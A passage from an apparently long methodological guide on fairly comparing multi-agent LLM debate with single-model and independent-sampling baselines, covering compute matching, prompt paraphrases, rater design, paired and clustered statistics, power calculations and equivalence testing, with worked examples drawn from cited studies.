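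*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) used a single pass of this kind to test debate on research proposals. One agent drafted a proposal, reviewed it against the same five criteria as the critic in the full system, and revised it, all in one response. Its proposal and the full system's then went through the same rewriting step. On 30 topics, the single agent scored 33.0 overall, where 50 apparently means level with the full system. It was level on feasibility but far behind on novelty (19.2) and expected effectiveness (11.7). This is a good result for debate, but the study had no condition that merged several independent proposals, so the full system's advantage could come from having more attempts.

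If the debate arms perform better, the researcher should add a self-correction control, in which agents revise without seeing one another's work. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) included such a control in a study of comments on economic events. Agents that saw only their own text used more varied vocabulary than agents in any form of debate, but the study didn't measure whether their comments were better.

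### Working through the scores

Suppose the six arms get these average scores:

| Arm | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain answer from A | 60 |
| Long single pass by A | 63 |
| Six independent answers from A | 66 |
| Six independent answers from the mixed roster | 67 |
| Same-model debate | 65 |
| Mixed-model debate | 68 |

The headline would be that debate among different models beats a single model by eight points. The other arms show where those points come from:

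- More answers: 66 − 60 = +6
- Mixing models, without an exchange: 67 − 66 = +1
- Exchange, without mixing models: 65 − 66 = −1
- Mixing and exchange together: 68 − (66 + 1 − 1) = +2

The last line compares the mixed-model debate with the score it would get if the effects of mixing and exchange added up. The debate scores two points higher than that because exchange lowers the score by a point among copies of A but raises it by a point among different models. We would expect this if different models are better at catching one another's mistakes.

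Generating six answers instead of one accounts for six points of the headline gain, or three quarters of it, and requires neither a debate nor a second model. The long single pass gains three of those six points, so some of the improvement may come from more writing and better instructions.

A single average effect for each ingredient can be misleading. Here, exchange lowers the score by one point without mixing and raises it by one point with mixing, so its average effect is zero. Mixing adds one point without exchange and three points with it (68 − 65). Researchers should therefore report the scores of all four arms.

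Real results can be even less favourable to debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied a similar calculation to Choi and colleagues' results. On average, debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single answer, but a vote over sampled answers scored 7.6 points higher, so debate was 3.1 points worse than the vote. Across the full audit, multi-agent methods beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also had a sampled baseline, but in 53 of these they did not beat that baseline. Most of the nine audited studies were sceptical of multi-agent methods, so the proportion may differ in the wider literature.

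*The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) reports the experiment closest to this design. The researchers gave optimisation problems to teams that mixed Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and to teams of copies of one model, all with equal budgets. A program scored the solutions, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with independent attempts, debate raised the score of same-model teams by 0.012 and lowered the score of mixed teams by 0.078. The combined effect was therefore −0.09 (−0.078 minus 0.012), whereas it was positive in the invented example. Across the methods tested, solutions became more alike as soon as agents read one another's complete work, so mixed teams lost the variety that made them useful.

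This may not carry over to alignment questions. A program could pick the best of several independent solutions, which helps a varied team a great deal, but no such program exists for answers about fraud. It was also uncertain whether debate helped same-model teams more than mixed ones, with an estimated 88% probability that it did.

### Choosing the single model

A is the baseline, so the choice of A affects every result. The right choice is the model that does best on a separate set of alignment questions, scored by the same kind of raters, because a model that leads on mathematics may not give the best advice about fraud.

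Choosing the best single model by its score on the test questions biases the comparison against debate. Suppose models A, B and C are equally good, with a true average score of 60, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The highest of the three scores will average about 61.3, so a debate that is as good as its members would appear about 1.3 points worse than the "best" model.

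Using the average member as the baseline biases the result in favour of debate. If A scores 60, B 56 and C 52, and the mixed-model debate scores 68, the gain is 8 points over A but 12 over the average of 56. The extra four points are the difference between A and the average.

The separate questions should test each model in the role it will have in the experiment. The model that writes the best single answer may not benefit most when a synthesiser merges six of its answers. If the budget allows, the researcher should test merging six answers from each model and use the model with the best merged answers in the same-model arms. If that model isn't A, the experiment should still include A's plain answer.

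Researchers should also choose a form of debate using different questions from those they test it on. If they try many forms and report the one that scores best on the test questions, luck will inflate its score. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a choice among 20 designs with no real advantage. A naive procedure wrongly certified a gain 24.6% of the time, and keeping selection separate from testing reduced this to 2.0%. Ferreira and colleagues similarly calculated the weights for their weighted votes from one set of problems and applied them to a new set, where the vote's lead over debate was again 1.35 points.

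### Equal by which measure

All four arms generate six answers, but their other resource use differs. Suppose each answer has 300 tokens, each debater reads all three first answers before revising, and the synthesiser reads six answers and writes 300 tokens. The table leaves out the tokens in the question and instructions, and uses Claude Fable 5.2's prices for every model.

| Measure | Independent arms | Debate arms | Question it answers |
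|---|---|---|---|
| Answers generated | 6 | 6 | Is a revision worth more than another attempt? |
| Generated tokens | 2,100 | 2,100 | Does debate win only because its agents write more? |
| Total tokens | 3,900 | 6,600 | Does a gain remain after counting what agents read? |
| Money | 9.8 cents | 12.0 cents | Which method should a paying user choose? |
| Time, in answers written one after another | 2 | 3 | Which method suits a user who is waiting? |

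The measures can differ even more in practice. Ferreira and colleagues' same-model debates used 3.4 times as many total tokens as the vote, but generated only 1.06 times as many and took 1.61 times as long.

The count of generated tokens should include hidden reasoning, which can be much longer than the answer. Models that adjust how much they reason may also use more or fewer tokens than planned, so the researcher has to record what each arm actually used. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi adds another measure, the use of outside tools such as web searches or programs that check an answer. The simplest solution is to give every arm the same tools and documents.

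A fair comparison doesn't need to equalize all of these measures, and no design can do so at once. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, a claim that debate helps requires a baseline that used at least as much of the chosen resource as the debate, while a claim that debate doesn't help requires only a baseline that used no more. In the example, the same-model debate loses to six independent answers from A, which use no more of any resource, so that result holds for every measure in the table. The mixed-model debate's one-point lead over independent mixed answers holds only for answers and generated tokens, because the debate used more of everything else.

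To test that lead further, the researcher has to give the independent arm more answers. For a vote, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of samples that use as many tokens as a debate:

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the fraction of a sample's tokens that are in the answer rather than the prompt. The first term counts the answers that agents write, and the second counts the answers they read from one another. With three agents, two rounds and a very short prompt, the debate uses about as many tokens as twelve samples, or fifteen if agents also reread their own answers.

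A synthesiser lowers the number of independent answers needed to match the debate, because it has to read every extra answer. In the example, eleven independent answers use at least as many total tokens as the debate, and eight cost at least as much money. Adding more answers can't match the debate's running time, since a computer can generate them all at once, but making them longer can. If the mixed-model debate still beats eleven independent answers, its advantage doesn't come from using more tokens.

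### Prompts

The wording of the instructions can change a score by more than the effect under study. In Zhang and colleagues' 2025 experiments, adding "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-4o-mini's score by as little as 1.2 points on competition mathematics and as much as 15.4 points on academic knowledge. If only the debate arms in the invented example had received such an instruction, it could have produced the whole eight-point gain.

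Some of the apparent effect of wording comes from the way researchers mark answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve prompt templates for each. When a program scored the answer options mechanically, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When an AI judge compared the model's response with the correct answer, accuracy averaged 90.3% and typically varied by only half a point, because the wording had mostly changed how the model expressed its answer.

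Individual questions were less stable than the averages. Human annotators checked a sample from all six benchmarks and found that on 27% of questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. Alignment questions may be even more sensitive, because a model can change its emphasis or advice without becoming clearly right or wrong. The effect of tone in Qian's experiment showed that debate prompts need particular care.

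Scores can vary noticeably between runs even when the instructions to raters stay the same. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, tested two rewordings of its scoring prompts on reviews of 30 papers. For a score based on critical flaws, results from the reworded prompts had rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.76 with the original results. Running the original prompts again gave a correlation of 0.68, so rewording changed the scores no more than a repeat did.

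The best way to keep a result from depending on the wording of the prompts is to write several paraphrases of each instruction and use every paraphrase in every arm. Suppose the mixed-model debate's lead over independent mixed answers is +3, −1, +2 and 0 points under four paraphrases. The average lead is one point, but a researcher who used only the first paraphrase would report three. A paraphrase that raises every arm's score equally doesn't change the lead.

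Debate includes an instruction about how agents should respond to one another, which the independent arms lack. This gives its designer an extra chance to improve the result. The researcher should therefore test the same number of drafts of each arm's instructions, say five, on the separate questions, and then keep the best draft for each arm unchanged. The arms should also share any advice about what makes a good answer. If debaters are told to consider who might be harmed, a model that answers alone should be told that too.

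Ferreira and colleagues found that giving models characters to play can lower accuracy, so either every arm of the comparison should use them or none should. In the ordinary debates, Zargari Marandi gave agents neutral names and shuffled their speaking order so that neither a role nor a fixed position would favour one model.

### Running the experiment

All the systems being compared have to answer the same questions, even when the comparison is only about cost. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single agents used about 121,000 tokens per task on average, nearly twice as many as teams of agents. But the single agents had mostly received the type of task that needs the most tokens, so the figures are weak evidence of which method is cheaper.

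The researcher should also run every arm several times. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) compared two ways for agents to share information about failed attempts. On the first attempt at each of 100 customer-service tasks, the agents had nothing to share yet, so the two methods were effectively the same. One still beat the other by 18 points in the first run, then trailed by 3 points in the second. Seven of ten recently published coordination methods had reported gains smaller than the differences that could arise this way. The size of these differences is specific to one model and one benchmark, and Kaliyev and Maryanskyy did not rerun the published methods. But a single run of 100 tasks isn't enough to establish a gain of a few points.

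One unusual task can distort a comparison even when the runs are repeated. Ann and colleagues found that mixing models raised scores by 0.188 on three tasks, but by only 0.014 after they removed one task on which GPT-4o gave the same high-scoring answer every time. It is therefore worth recalculating the result with each task, and each model, left out in turn.

Before anyone rates the answers, the researcher should count the empty and cut-off replies in each arm. Transcript overflow and tight token limits have made debate look better than it is in some studies and worse in others. Ferreira and colleagues' rule is that a model's context window must hold at least the number of agents times the number of rounds times the tokens allowed per turn. Three agents debating for two rounds at 20,000 tokens per turn would need 120,000 tokens. If a limit caused the failures, the researcher should raise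 it for every arm and rerun the affected questions. Refusals to answer should stay in the results, because a user would receive them too.

The final texts need a common length and format, such as 300 words of plain prose without headings. They also shouldn't contain clues to how they were made, such as the phrase "after weighing the other agents' views," which reveals that a text came from a debate. The researcher can check for clues by asking raters to guess which method produced each text. If the raters do clearly better than chance, some clues remain.

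Raters should see the answers to each question in random order and without labels. AI judges should not be among the models being compared, and no model that selects or merges answers during the experiment should also rate them. Ann and colleagues separated these roles by using one scoring program during the search for solutions and a stricter, hidden one at the end. The two programs ranked the methods differently on three of nine tasks, so a method can adapt to the scorer used during the search without doing equally well on a new one.

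People should rate at least some of the answers, because people and AI judges can prefer different methods. The researcher can include a few answers with obvious faults to check that raters are paying attention. Zargari Marandi tested an AI judge this way with five pairs of comments, each with one relevant and one irrelevant comment, and the judge preferred the relevant one every time. The test is easy, so passing it is only a minimum requirement.

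Finally, the researcher should publish the plan before generating any test answers. The plan should specify the main comparison, the budget measure, the prompts, the number of questions and runs, and the rules for handling failed replies. Havranek and Irsova publicly registered their experiment in advance. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi fixed the plan for an experiment before analysing any results but didn't register it publicly, which gives outsiders less assurance. For the experiment described here, the most informative main comparison is between mixed-model debate and independent answers from the same models, because the two differ only in the exchange between models.

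### Checklist

- Run all four arms with the same number of answers and the same synthesiser.
- Add a plain answer and a long single pass that argues both sides.
- Choose the single model, the form of debate and the prompts on separate questions.
- Record answers, generated tokens, total tokens, money and time for every arm.
- If debate wins, repeat the comparison with a baseline that uses at least as much of the chosen resource.
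- Use every paraphrase in every arm, with equal tuning and the same tools.
- Give personas to every arm or to none.
- Ask every arm the same questions, several times.
- Count empty and cut-off replies before rating.
- Give the final texts one length and format, then mask and shuffle them.
- Use raters from outside the roster, including people.
- Register the plan, and report every design that was tried.

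## What a small difference can and cannot establish

Even a well-designed experiment often finds a small difference that could be due to chance. In Sarabamoun's comparison of debate with a single model on alignment questions, debate scored 0.35 points higher. This is a good example because the paper includes enough numbers to recalculate the result.

### Recalculating a gain of 0.35 points

The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary, while the standard error measures how much their average would vary if someone repeated the experiment. For n independent scores, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

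The paper gives overall scores of 3.13 ± 1.09 for the single model and 3.48 ± 1.05 for debate. Suppose each ± is a standard deviation and each side had 75 scores. The paper doesn't state this split, but the printed averages fit it. For argument quality, 91/75 and 122/75 round to the printed 1.21 and 1.63, and their difference, 31/75, rounds to the printed gain of 0.41 (subtracting the rounded averages would give 0.42). If all the scores are independent, the standard error of the overall difference is

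√(1.09²/75 + 1.05²/75) = 0.175

The 95% interval then runs from 0.01 to 0.69. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good, is 0.045. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so this result is only just significant.

The table's caption says the ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, but that can't be right if there were 75 scores on each side. The ± 2.39 for the single model's attention to safety would then imply a standard deviation of 10.6, and scores between 1 and 10 can't have a standard deviation much above 4.5. If the caption were right, the interval for the difference would run from −1.16 to 1.86, and the gain would be far too small to distinguish from chance.

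Another approach is to treat the ten published category differences as the data. They average 0.352 with a standard deviation of 0.445, so the standard error is 0.445/√10 = 0.141. The ratio of the average to its standard error, called t, is 2.5. This analysis assumes that the categories are an independent sample of possible topics, that they deserve equal weight, and that their differences roughly follow a bell curve.

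| Analysis | Gain | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 independent scores a side, ± read as standard deviation | 0.35 | 0.01 to 0.69 | 0.045 |
| The same scores, ± read as confidence interval | 0.35 | −1.16 to 1.86 | 0.65 |
| Ten category differences | 0.35 | 0.03 to 0.67 | 0.034 |
| Nine category differences, without truthfulness | 0.25 | −0.004 to 0.51 | 0.053 |

A sign test avoids the bell-curve assumption by counting only which method won each category. Debate won eight of ten, and a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven 10.9% of the time. This count leaves out the size of the differences, and debate's wins were mostly larger than its losses. *mimeo* (2026), a study of instructions for AI agents, used a test that keeps the sizes and reverses the signs of the differences in every possible combination. Sarabamoun's ten differences allow 1,024 combinations, and 34 of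 them give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one, for a p-value of 0.033.

The truthfulness category probably contains a single proposition. Its published differences are multiples of 0.2, as they would be from averaging five whole-number scores on each side. Some other categories have differences that require ten scores. If five categories contain one proposition and five contain two, the total is 15, as the paper says, and the weighted average gain is 0.347, which matches the published 0.35. That one proposition therefore accounts for about a quarter of the gain.

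The p-values from reasonable analyses range from 0.03 to 0.11. A researcher who chose an analysis after seeing the results could pick whichever one suited their argument, so the published plan should specify the analysis.

### What pairing does

Some questions bring out good answers from any method, and others bring out poor ones. A paired comparison removes much of this shared variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a paired difference in a form equivalent to

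SE = √[(s_A² + s_B² − 2 r s_A s_B) / n]

Here s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores, r is the correlation between their scores on the same question, and n is the number of questions. When r is zero, the formula is the same as the unpaired one, and the standard error falls as r rises.

Sarabamoun doesn't report the correlation, but we can calculate how it would change the result if the experiment consisted of 75 independent pairs:

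| Correlation between the methods' scores | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.175 | 0.01 to 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.124 | 0.11 to 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.078 | 0.20 to 0.50 |

The same averages can therefore be borderline or convincing evidence, depending on a number that most papers leave out. Readers can calculate that number if a paper publishes both scores for every question.

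Pairing can't remove the randomness in each model's answers, because the methods don't share it. Averaging several answers to each question reduces it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated the benefit of pairing and averaging on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without either, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

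For right-or-wrong answers, the standard paired method is McNemar's test. It ignores questions that both methods get right or both get wrong. If only debate is right on b questions and only the other method is right on c, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) applied the test to two ways of scoring 2,250 tutoring dialogues. An AI judge passed 949 dialogues that a strict matching rule failed, and the rule passed 67 that the judge failed, so the statistic was (949 − 67)²/(949 + 67) = 765.7.

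The same test could show whether debate's 13-question lead over voting in Wunderlich and colleagues' experiment was due to chance. If debate alone was right on 57 of the 1,000 questions and the vote alone on 44, the statistic is 1.7, which is not significant. If the numbers were 25 and 12, it is 4.6, which is. The lead is therefore significant only if the two methods rarely disagreed. *PEAR* (2026) uses McNemar's test to compare a debate method that varies how agents communicate with the best fixed arrangement, and finds significant gains in all eight comparisons. Those comparisons don't show that the method beats a single model.

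On alignment questions, McNemar's test works for yes-or-no features of an answer, such as whether it mentions that the assistant may have misread the company's files.

### Repeated runs are not new questions

Sarabamoun's 150 debates covered only 15 propositions. If debate happens to work well for the proposition about basic income, all five debates on it will tend to show a gain, so they aren't five independent pieces of evidence about alignment questions in general. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to using language models in psychology, lists a similar mistake, in which researchers count repeated outputs from one model as independent participants.

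Suppose the difference in score between a debate answer and a single-model answer to the same question has a variance of 1, with 0.25 from real variation in debate's gain between questions and 0.75 from randomness in the answers. One pair of answers on each of 75 questions gives a standard error of √(1/75) = 0.115 for the average difference. Five pairs on each of 15 questions give √(0.25/15 + 0.75/75) = 0.163. Even an unlimited number of pairs on 15 questions would give √(0.25/15) = 0.129, so repeating those questions cannot match the precision of 75 different ones.

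Statisticians describe this loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of observations per question and ρ is the correlation between observations on the same question. In the example ρ is 0.25 and m is 5, so the design effect is 2, and the 75 pairs are worth 37.5 independent ones.

Paraphrases and variants of a question cause the same problem. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing names and numbers. The standard deviation of a model's score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%. The loss of precision is much smaller when related questions have less in common. In a set of programming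 tasks, 40 tasks from two software projects gave about as precise a score as 26 chosen at random.

Clustered standard errors correct for related questions by treating each group of them as the independent unit. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that this correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. But the correction works poorly when there are few groups. When Qiu resampled whole templates and had only ten of them, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 85% of the time. Estimating ρ from a separate pilot and using it to widen the ordinary interval raised coverage to between 93% and 98%.

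Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem either. Sarabamoun used a temperature of 0.1, so if the baseline was always the same model, its five answers to each proposition may have been nearly identical and provided little more evidence than a single answer.

### What the result is a sample of

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark described the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers tested people on a few words or sentences and drew conclusions about language in general, but their analyses accounted only for differences between people, not for the choice of words or sentences. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that in extreme cases the usual tests gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended, so a test with an intended rate of 5% would give them at least half the time.

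The fallacy also affects research on language models. An influential study reported that 25 models did worse on new variants of 100 school mathematics problems, and concluded that they lacked genuine reasoning ability. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-tested 20 of the models with an analysis that treats the 100 original problems as a sample, and found a significant change in only eight. The consistent drop across models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the models answered variants of the same problems.

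A claim that debate improves answers about alignment covers questions, prompts, rosters and raters beyond those the experiment sampled, so the uncertainty has to include how much the gain varies across all of them.

Suppose debate's gain varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 between questions, 0.1 between wordings of the prompts, 0.2 between rosters and 0.2 between raters. If these sources of variation simply add up, and each roster debates each question once, with the same randomness in the answers as before, the standard errors are:

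| Questions | Prompt wordings | Rosters | Raters | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 150 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.23 |
| 150 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.14 |

In this example, adding four raters helps more than writing 135 new questions. The example's numbers are invented, but Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that raters can be the largest source of uncertainty. When three AI judges rated the safety of 141 responses, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the uncertainty in the average rating, and the judges' disagreement about particular responses accounted for another 17%. The wording of the judges' prompts alone accounted for less than 0.5%. In this and another application, ordinary standard errors were 53–70% too small.

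Messing measured variation in average ratings, not in the difference between two methods' ratings. A judge who is strict with everyone lowers both methods' scores equally, which leaves the difference unchanged, but a judge's preference for the kind of text that debates produce does affect it. Sarabamoun's experiment had only one rater, so we can't estimate from it how much that preference varies among raters.

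Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by making a narrower claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. Someone who only wants to know whether debate did better on Sarabamoun's 15 propositions can ignore how the gain varies between propositions. Someone who will always use the same roster doesn't need to test others.

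### How many questions an experiment needs

The power of an experiment is its chance of finding a significant result when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If the paired differences have a standard deviation s, the number of independent questions needed to detect a true difference δ is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² s² / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With s = 1, detecting a gain of 0.35 takes about 64 questions and detecting a gain of 0.1 takes about 785. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of questions needed. With only 15 questions, the true gain must be at least 0.7 for 80% power.

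If scores are expensive but questions are plentiful, one answer from each method per question is usually the most efficient design. If good questions are scarce, repeated answers help. Miller's version of the formula divides the part of s² that comes from randomness in the answers by the number of answers. With the same split as before, 0.25 from questions and 0.75 from answers, the requirements are:

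| Answers per method on each question | Questions to detect 0.35 | Questions to detect 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 785 |
| 5 | 26 | 314 |
| Unlimited | 16 | 196 |

Collecting five answers to each question from each method reduces the number of questions needed by 60% but doubles the number of answers to rate, from 128 to 260 in the first case.

The formula gives intervals that are slightly too narrow when there are few questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested ordinary 95% intervals on simulated right-or-wrong scores. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. If a model gets all 20 questions right, the ordinary interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that its accuracy is certain to be 100%. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals, or the Wilson interval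 for a single model's accuracy.

### Why small studies exaggerate

With a standard error of 0.175, a gain has to reach 0.34 to be significant. If debate's true gain were 0.1, any significant gain from an experiment like Sarabamoun's would therefore be at least three times too large. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend calculating how often a significant result would have the wrong sign, and by how much it would exaggerate the effect on average. For Sarabamoun's experiment, assuming 75 independent scores a side, the results are:

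| True gain | Chance of a significant result | Wrong sign, if significant | Average exaggeration, if significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 6% | 4.2 times |
| 0.2 | 21% | 0.5% | 2.2 times |
| 0.35 | 52% | almost never | 1.4 times |

The assumed true gain has to come from evidence outside the study, since using the study's own estimate would assume it is right. Gelman and Carlin illustrate this with a study that found attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter. Research on birth ratios suggested that any real difference was well below 1 point. Even if it were 1 point, a statistically significant result from that study would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and be about eight times too large on average.

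No earlier experiment gives a reliable estimate of debate's effect on Sarabamoun's scale. But in tests with a fair baseline, debate has often helped only slightly or done worse than the baseline, as in the deficit of 1.04 points across Ferreira and colleagues' 80 mixed teams. So it is reasonable to expect a larger repeat of Sarabamoun's experiment to find a gain below 0.35.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a reply to Gelman and Carlin, argues that calculating these errors is less useful than testing whether an effect exceeds a chosen minimum. If the smallest worthwhile gain were 0.2 points, Sarabamoun's result would fail that test, because the data are reasonably consistent with a true gain of 0.2 or less (one-sided p-value about 0.2).

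### Many scores and large percentages

If debate and a single model were equally good, and a researcher tested five independent qualities at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With 50 tests, one for each quality in each of ten categories, it would be 92%. Real qualities are correlated, which usually lowers the chance of a false positive but doesn't eliminate it.

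The Holm correction limits the chance of any false positive among several tests. It compares the smallest of five p-values with 0.05/5, the next smallest with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first that fails. Applied to Sarabamoun's five qualities, again with 75 independent scores a side, it gives the following:

| Quality | Gain | 95% interval | p-value | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
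| Depth of reasoning | 0.80 | 0.15 to 1.45 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Argument quality | 0.41 | −0.12 to 0.95 | 0.13 | not reached |
| Focus on alignment | 0.19 | −0.42 to 0.79 | 0.55 | not reached |
| Attention to safety | 0.15 | −0.60 to 0.89 | 0.70 | not reached |
| Coherence | 0.08 | −0.52 to 0.68 | 0.79 | not reached |

None of the five gains is significant after the correction, though a paired analysis might change that. In contrast, Elasky and colleagues report that their main gains from judged debate remain significant after a Holm correction within each group of tests. A researcher can avoid the need for a correction by naming one main outcome in advance and treating the others as exploratory.

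The 34% improvement in argument quality has a p-value of 0.13 even before the correction. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If every score were one point lower, so that the scale ran from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, the average would rise from 0.21 to 0.63, a gain of about 200%. If every score were ten points higher instead, the gain would be under 4%. The texts are the same in each case, so a percentage gain on a rating scale has no fixed meaning.

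Dividing the difference by the standard deviation avoids this problem. Sarabamoun's overall gain is about a third of a standard deviation. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen debate would outscore a randomly chosen single-model text about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the methods were equal. This figure is easier to interpret than a percentage gain, but it still depends on how varied the texts are.

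### Showing that two methods are practically equal

A difference that isn't significant doesn't prove that two methods are equal, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment with the gpt-oss models, debate beat consultancy by 1.4 points, with a p-value of 0.23. That p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.9 to 3.7 points, so debate could be slightly worse than consultancy or usefully better.

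To show practical equality, researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. They then use a procedure called two one-sided tests to check whether the true difference is above the lower end of the margin and below the upper end. At the 5% level, this gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% interval lies within the margin. For the gpt-oss models, the 90% interval is roughly −0.5 to 3.3 points, so the result supports practical equality with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 3.

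Whether two conditions count as equivalent can depend on the margin. In one experiment in *MisconceptDialogue*, all 15 pairs of conditions were equivalent with a margin of 10 points, but only three were with a margin of 5. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), which used AI judges to compare exam questions from different sources, set its margin in advance as the smallest effect of interest. For alignment answers, a researcher could set the margin by asking readers how large a difference in score must be for them to notice it reliably, or for it to change what they would do.

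*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) allows three verdicts. Two methods are separable if their difference is significant and larger than the margin, equivalent if the 90% interval lies within the margin, and undetermined otherwise. With a margin of 0.2, Sarabamoun's gain would count as separable, although its interval includes gains as small as 0.01. A stricter rule would require the whole interval to lie above the margin.

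A difference can also be statistically clear but too small to matter. The deficit in Ferreira and colleagues' study has a 95% interval of 0.52 to 1.61 points, which excludes zero but falls within a margin of 2 points.

Showing that two methods perform equally well usually takes more data than detecting a large difference. If the methods are truly equal and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1, an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 needs about 214 questions for 80% power, and one with a margin of 0.1 needs about 856.

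Comparing the single model with itself also helps. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, which runs two samples from the same model through the full analysis. If repeated tests find significant differences much more than 5% of the time, the analysis underestimates the uncertainty.

### Four separate claims

"Debate is better than a single model" can combine four claims, and evidence for one of them isn't evidence for the rest.

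| Claim | Evidence it needs | Sarabamoun's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The difference isn't due to chance | A paired analysis chosen in advance, with enough independent questions | Borderline, with p-values of 0.03 to 0.11 |
| Mixing models or exchange between them caused it | Arms that change one ingredient at a time, with the same budget | None, since the baseline is undefined |
| It is large enough to matter | An interval that lies entirely above a margin set in advance, on scores that reflect what users need | No margin, and one AI model's scores |
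| It holds for other models and questions | Several rosters, prompts and raters, and new questions | Five rosters, one scoring model and 15 propositions |

The claim about causes needs the most data when it concerns a combined effect, such as exchange helping only when the models differ. Measuring this effect means comparing the gain from exchange when the models differ with the gain when they are the same. If all four arms are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the variance of this comparison is twice that of a single difference, so detecting a combined effect of 0.35 points would take about 128 questions instead of 64. Combined effects are often smaller than the headline gain, and detecting an effect half that size would take over 500 questions.

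Whether a gain is worthwhile depends on its cost as well as its size. A gain of 0.35 points might be worth eight times the price when a company is deciding how its AI assistant should handle suspected fraud, but not when someone is asking a casual question.

Repeating the experiment with new questions and different models gives better evidence that the result holds more widely than adding more runs of the original experiment. New models also replace old ones quickly, so even a precise result for one set of models may soon describe models that nobody uses. If debate's gain is similar across several generations of models, it is more likely to hold for the next one.
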